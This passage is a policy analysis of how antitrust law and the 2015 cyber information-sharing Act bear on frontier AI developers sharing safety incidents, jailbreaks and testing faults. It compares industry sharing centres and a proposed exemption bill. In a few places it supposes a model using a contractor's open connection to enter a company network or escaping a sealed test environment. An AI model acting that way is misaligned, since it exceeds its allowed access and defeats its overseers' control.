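The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) states that current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for AI threats. Just Security agrees that the 2015 Act does not cover the current set of risks. These claims are broadly right but too sweeping, because the Act protects information about weaknesses in computer systems, including weaknesses no one has attacked.

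The contractor's open connection is the best example, because isolation from the internet is a security control, and a setting that could help defeat it fits the Act's definition of a security vulnerability. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it should apply even if only a model used the connection. After a model has entered a real company's network, the address it came from and the method it used are also indicators, because the company's defenders need them whether the intrusion came from a criminal or a test. The Act is much less likely to cover an explanation of how training made the model reckless, since nobody needs that to recognize the intrusion.

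| Disclosure | Could the 2015 Act cover it without an outside attacker? |
|---|---|
| Signs of a misuse campaign | The case doesn't arise, because misuse requires a user |
| A method that defeats safeguards | Yes, if the safeguard protects a computer system or its data; probably not if it only stops the model from giving dangerous advice |
| A fault in a testing contractor | Probably, for the open connection and the intrusion |
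| A dangerous-capability result | Only for software flaws and attack methods the test revealed, not for the score |
| A plan to delay a model | No, because the Act does not permit exchanges about future competitive planning |

The Act also doesn't always cover incidents that involve an outsider. A person who asks a model for help with a biological weapon isn't threatening a computer system. Distillation is also a difficult case, because the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service or licenses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies are looking for distillation attempts that violate their terms of service. If the copiers also used stolen credentials, the companies would have a stronger claim to protection.

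Congress may amend the Act, but the changes under discussion might not solve this problem. The House's ten-year renewal would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Those provisions concern AI as a tool for defending networks and don't necessarily cover a model that misbehaves.

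### How the two industries differ

| | Car industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | About 80 in Auto-ISAC, including some 30 automakers | Six in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shared suppliers | Many, selling parts and software | Some, including contractors that test models |
| Other members who could have sent an anonymous report | About 79 | Five |
| Speed of change | Cars stay in use for many years, and repairs can take months | New models appear within months, and developers can change hosted models centrally |
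| Safety regulator | NHTSA, which can order recalls | No federal equivalent; some states and the EU require reports |

Because there are so few leading developers, their security chiefs can get to know each other and would soon notice if one company never contributed. But in a group of six, an anonymous report does little to hide its sender, since each reader has only five candidates. Details narrow the list further, because a report about a model that writes code or generates video points to the companies that sell such models. The companies also aren't fully independent of each other. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, according to aicentral.

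In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House official Ryan Baasch counts "at least five frontier AI labs", a small group for anonymous sharing. Adding smaller developers, model testers and companies that build products on the labs' models would strengthen anonymity and spread warnings further, but each new member could also leak information.

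AI developers replace their models quickly, which affects both how long a warning stays useful and how commercially sensitive it is. A year-old report about a modem can still help an automaker, but a report of a jailbreak may be worthless once the developer has replaced the model. Launch dates also matter more than they do for cars. Baasch said that one developer's model overtakes another's on some test every week, so a few weeks' notice of a delay could be valuable to a rival. According to Just Security, Meserole estimated that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Taking months to approve an exchange could therefore use up much of the time in which it would help.

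Auto-ISAC also operates alongside a regulator that can order a recall if a company reads an alert and does nothing. AI developers have no such federal regulator. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, addresses incident reporting and would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that one of the bill's two sponsors was rewriting it to expand that reporting. Until such a law exists, a private exchange can warn developers about a danger, but in most cases no federal authority can make them fix it.

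### A communications center with eight members

The US communications industry has a center that is almost as small. In May 2026 AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). According to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), the founders concluded that no single company could see every threat. Their chief information security officers make up the first board, and an executive director runs the center day to day.

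The sector already had a body, formed in 1984, in which companies exchanged information with government agencies. The new center admits only private companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. The eight companies evidently saw a use for a smaller group without officials, though the announcement doesn't explain what the older body lacked.

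C2 ISAC shows that large rivals are willing to form a center without dozens of members. All eight founders have a seat on its board, so each can see how its reports are handled. AI developers could use the same structure. But the center was not expected to start work until June 2026, so it is too early to judge how much its members share. Like Auto-ISAC's membership figures, their willingness to join doesn't show how much they contribute.

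The founders also do business with each other. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile revealed plans for a joint satellite venture less than a week before the announcement, according to TelecomTV's *US telcos partner for cybersecurity initiative*. With so few companies, the same executives could easily meet in both the venture and the security center, though nothing suggests that they discussed the venture in the center. AI developers that invest in each other or buy each other's services would have the same problem. They could reduce it by sending security staff who have no part in those deals.

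### Guidance, a review letter or an exemption

Several researchers and interest groups want the antitrust agencies to state what AI developers may share. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity work. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, wants more certainty about safety testing and standards.

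The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz proposed a narrower version that would expressly protect the sharing of information about AI misuse, but would still treat exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans as "highly suspect" (a16z, 2026). This fits the five disclosures well, since it would protect signs of a misuse campaign but not news of a planned delay. A dangerous-capability result might or might not be protected, depending on how much it revealed about an unreleased model.

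Officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September 2026 that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large developers could use both to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq.

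The companies have not asked for the same thing either. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google did not require a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a narrow one, and that some smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest developers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these requests as one, although a developer can doubt that it needs permission to report a jailbreak and still need permission to agree on a pause.

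Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. One existing route is a business review letter. According to Lent and Schwartz (2026), *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, the Justice Department relaunched its program for these letters on 8 July 2026, but on 5 August it withdrew one it had issued in 1987. Companies therefore can't count on keeping a letter, even though one can evidently last for decades.

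Just Security objects that reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent problem. This delay is a serious drawback if companies need a letter for each new collaboration, but it matters less for a permanent exchange, whose members would need only one letter describing what they will share and what they will leave out. CyberPoint obtained such a letter in 2014 for a platform on which companies later exchanged reports without asking again. The Frontier Model Forum could obtain one covering signs of misuse, jailbreaks and testing faults. A letter would not bind private plaintiffs or states, but the remaining risk seems small for such technical material.

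A letter or guidance probably could not make a joint delay legally safe. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption for joint delays too. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another preferred guidance because it is easier to amend than a law. These are good reasons for caution, but without an exemption, developers that want to slow down together have little legal protection.

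### What the proposed exemption would allow

A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would exempt both exchanges of information and some joint delays. Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, list six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
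- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that allow unauthorized access with similar consequences, or on behalf of one of those countries

Several of the bill's six categories cover incidents that can occur without an outside attacker, so the bill would fill the main gap in the 2015 Act. For example, the loss-of-control category could cover a model that escapes a sealed test environment. But the list still leaves out many AI safety incidents. If a model gave thousands of people wrong doses for a common medicine, developers would have good reason to share information, but the incident wouldn't clearly fit any of the six categories.

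Companies could exchange information only in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve another aim. Sharing information about distillation may fail this test, because developers want to protect their sales as well as national security. A company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove its good faith and purpose, so it might go through much of a lawsuit before the exemption helped.

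Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department could ask a court to stop them if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by giving a less careful developer time to take the lead.

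The bill is looser than the 2015 Act in one respect. Both rule out price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but the bill leaves out the Act's references to customer lists and future competitive planning. The omission may be deliberate, since developers could hardly arrange a delay without discussing their plans. But it also makes it easier for companies to bring product plans into an ordinary exchange about a jailbreak, and which parts of that exchange were necessary would then have to be decided under the purpose test.

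The exemption does not appear to have become law by December 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defense bill earlier that year, but it is unclear whether that version survived. Representative Bob Latta proposed another version for the House's defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

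### Design choices for an AI exchange

Auto-ISAC's model suits three of the five disclosures: signs of misuse, methods that defeat safeguards, and faults in shared contractors. Developers can exchange these without revealing their plans, and one warning can quickly help several companies. An exchange should explicitly accept reports of failures and unauthorized actions, because a list limited to attacks and model flaws could exclude a contractor's mistake. It should also let senders correct their reports, since Anthropic's view of what caused its incidents changed between July and September.

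The comparison supports stricter limits on how companies use shared information than those Auto-ISAC has published. The Forum has only six members, so removing the sender's name does little to hide who sent a report, and a company needs some assurance that its report will stay with safety and security staff. The Forum's list of permitted uses is a good start. An independent analyst could also remove release dates, scores and customer names before rivals see a report. Each member should decide independently whom to serve, which contractor to hire and when to release a model, and record that it did so.

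It is harder to decide how to share results from unreleased models. Developers could share only the test and the safeguards, which is safer legally, or they could let an independent body see the full results and warn the other developers if it finds a shared danger. That body would learn more than any member, and the members would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets.

It is also unclear whether the exchange should send anything to the government. Keeping officials out may make engineers more candid, as it probably does at Auto-ISAC, but carmakers have a federal regulator that can act on safety defects. If AI developers shared a warning about a dangerous model, there might be nobody who could require its owner to withdraw it.

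The car industry also doesn't offer much help in deciding whom to admit. A larger group would reach smaller developers and answer some of the complaints that the exchange protects large companies from competition. But members of the Forum want to stop Chinese developers from copying their models through distillation, and are unlikely to give DeepSeek a list of the signs they look for. However, if a DeepSeek model escaped from a test, every member would want to know how it had happened. The exchange could send developers like DeepSeek warnings about testing faults and share the signs of distillation only with a smaller group, if its members could agree on which reports were safe to send.
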